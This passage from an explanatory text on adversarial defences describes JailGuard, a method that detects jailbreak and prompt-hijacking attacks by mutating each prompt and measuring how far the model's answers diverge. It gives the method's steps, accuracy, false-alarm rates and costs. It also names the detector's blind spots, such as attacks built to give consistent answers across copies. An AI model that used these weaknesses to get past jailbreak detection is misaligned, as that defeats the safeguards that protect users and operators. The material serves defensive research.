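The method still worked well when the attacker could query the detector. On news stories, the system classified 81–89% of attacked texts correctly, compared with 35–44% for the classifier alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of synonyms, which makes the attacker's search unreliable. Roth and colleagues' image detector relied on random noise, and an attack that averaged over the noise defeated it. A text attack that averaged over many random substitutions would be a harder test.

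### Prompts to language models

Attacks on chatbots mostly take two forms. A jailbreak gets the model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. A hijacking attack hides instructions in the input, for example in a document the model has to summarise, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Many of these prompts are elaborate, and small changes can stop them from working.

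Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, make eight altered copies of each prompt. For text, they insert punctuation, insert a mask marker (mostly in the sentences with the most repeated words), or translate the prompt into another language and back. For pictures, they use rotation, blur and fewer colour levels. The model answers every copy, and the detector compares the answers with one another:

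1. Turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of answers.
3. For each answer, list its similarities to all the answers and scale the list to add up to 1.
4. Compute the KL divergence between every two lists.
5. Flag the prompt if any divergence reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for pictures.

Suppose there are three copies, and the first two answers have a similarity of 0.98, while the third, perhaps a refusal, has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The largest divergence is about 0.12, so the detector flags the prompt. If the third answer's similarity were 0.9, the largest divergence would be only about 0.005. When the changes break the attack in every copy, all the answers are refusals and agree, so a separate rule flags any prompt that produces only refusals.

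Zhang and colleagues tested text prompts on GPT-3.5 and pictures on MiniGPT-4, both old models by 2026. Detection accuracy was 86.14% for text and 82.90% for pictures. For text, the detector caught 86.10% of attacks and passed 86.17% of harmless prompts, an FPR of 13.8%. For pictures, the FPR was about 21%, calculated from the published figures. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks, the text detector would catch 86 attacks and raise about 138,000 false alarms.

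Many false alarms come from open-ended requests. If a user asks for names for a group chat, the model may suggest different names each time, even for the same prompt. The detector can't distinguish this ordinary variation from the effect of altering the prompt. It also misses attacks that look like harmless requests, because the model answers every copy in much the same way.

Using more copies caught more attacks but caused more false alarms. Going from 2 copies to 32 raised the share of text attacks caught from 66.25% to 100%, but for most kinds of change, overall accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell. Much of this is due to the fifth step, where one unusual pair of answers is enough to flag a prompt, because 8 answers form 28 pairs and 32 answers form 496. A threshold that rose with the number of copies would reduce the false alarms.

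The only adaptive attack in the main tests added harmless text full of repeated words to draw the mask markers away from the original attack. It lowered detection by at most six percentage points. It was not designed to survive rewording, so the result may not apply to an attacker who aims for consistent answers across the copies.

### The cost of a generated answer

An image classifier needs one forward pass for each view. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a pass. Eight 300-token answers therefore take about 2,400 passes, although each pass handles only one new token.

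Zhang and colleagues estimate that a check with eight copies uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens and costs about $0.01 at GPT-3.5's prices. For a million prompts, that is $10,000, or about $116 for each of the 86 attacks caught in the example. If the system generates the eight answers as a batch, the check delays the real answer by one to two seconds. On MiniGPT-4, the batch needed 3.95 GB of extra memory, a quarter of what the model used. Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six copies when resources are limited.

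Stopping early would save less computation here than with images. The detector can stop as soon as two answers differ enough to flag the prompt, but it can pass a prompt only after comparing all the answers. Harmless prompts, which make up nearly all the traffic, would still need every copy. Cutting each answer short may reduce computation more, since a refusal usually appears in the first sentence, but this could miss hijacking attacks whose effect appears later.
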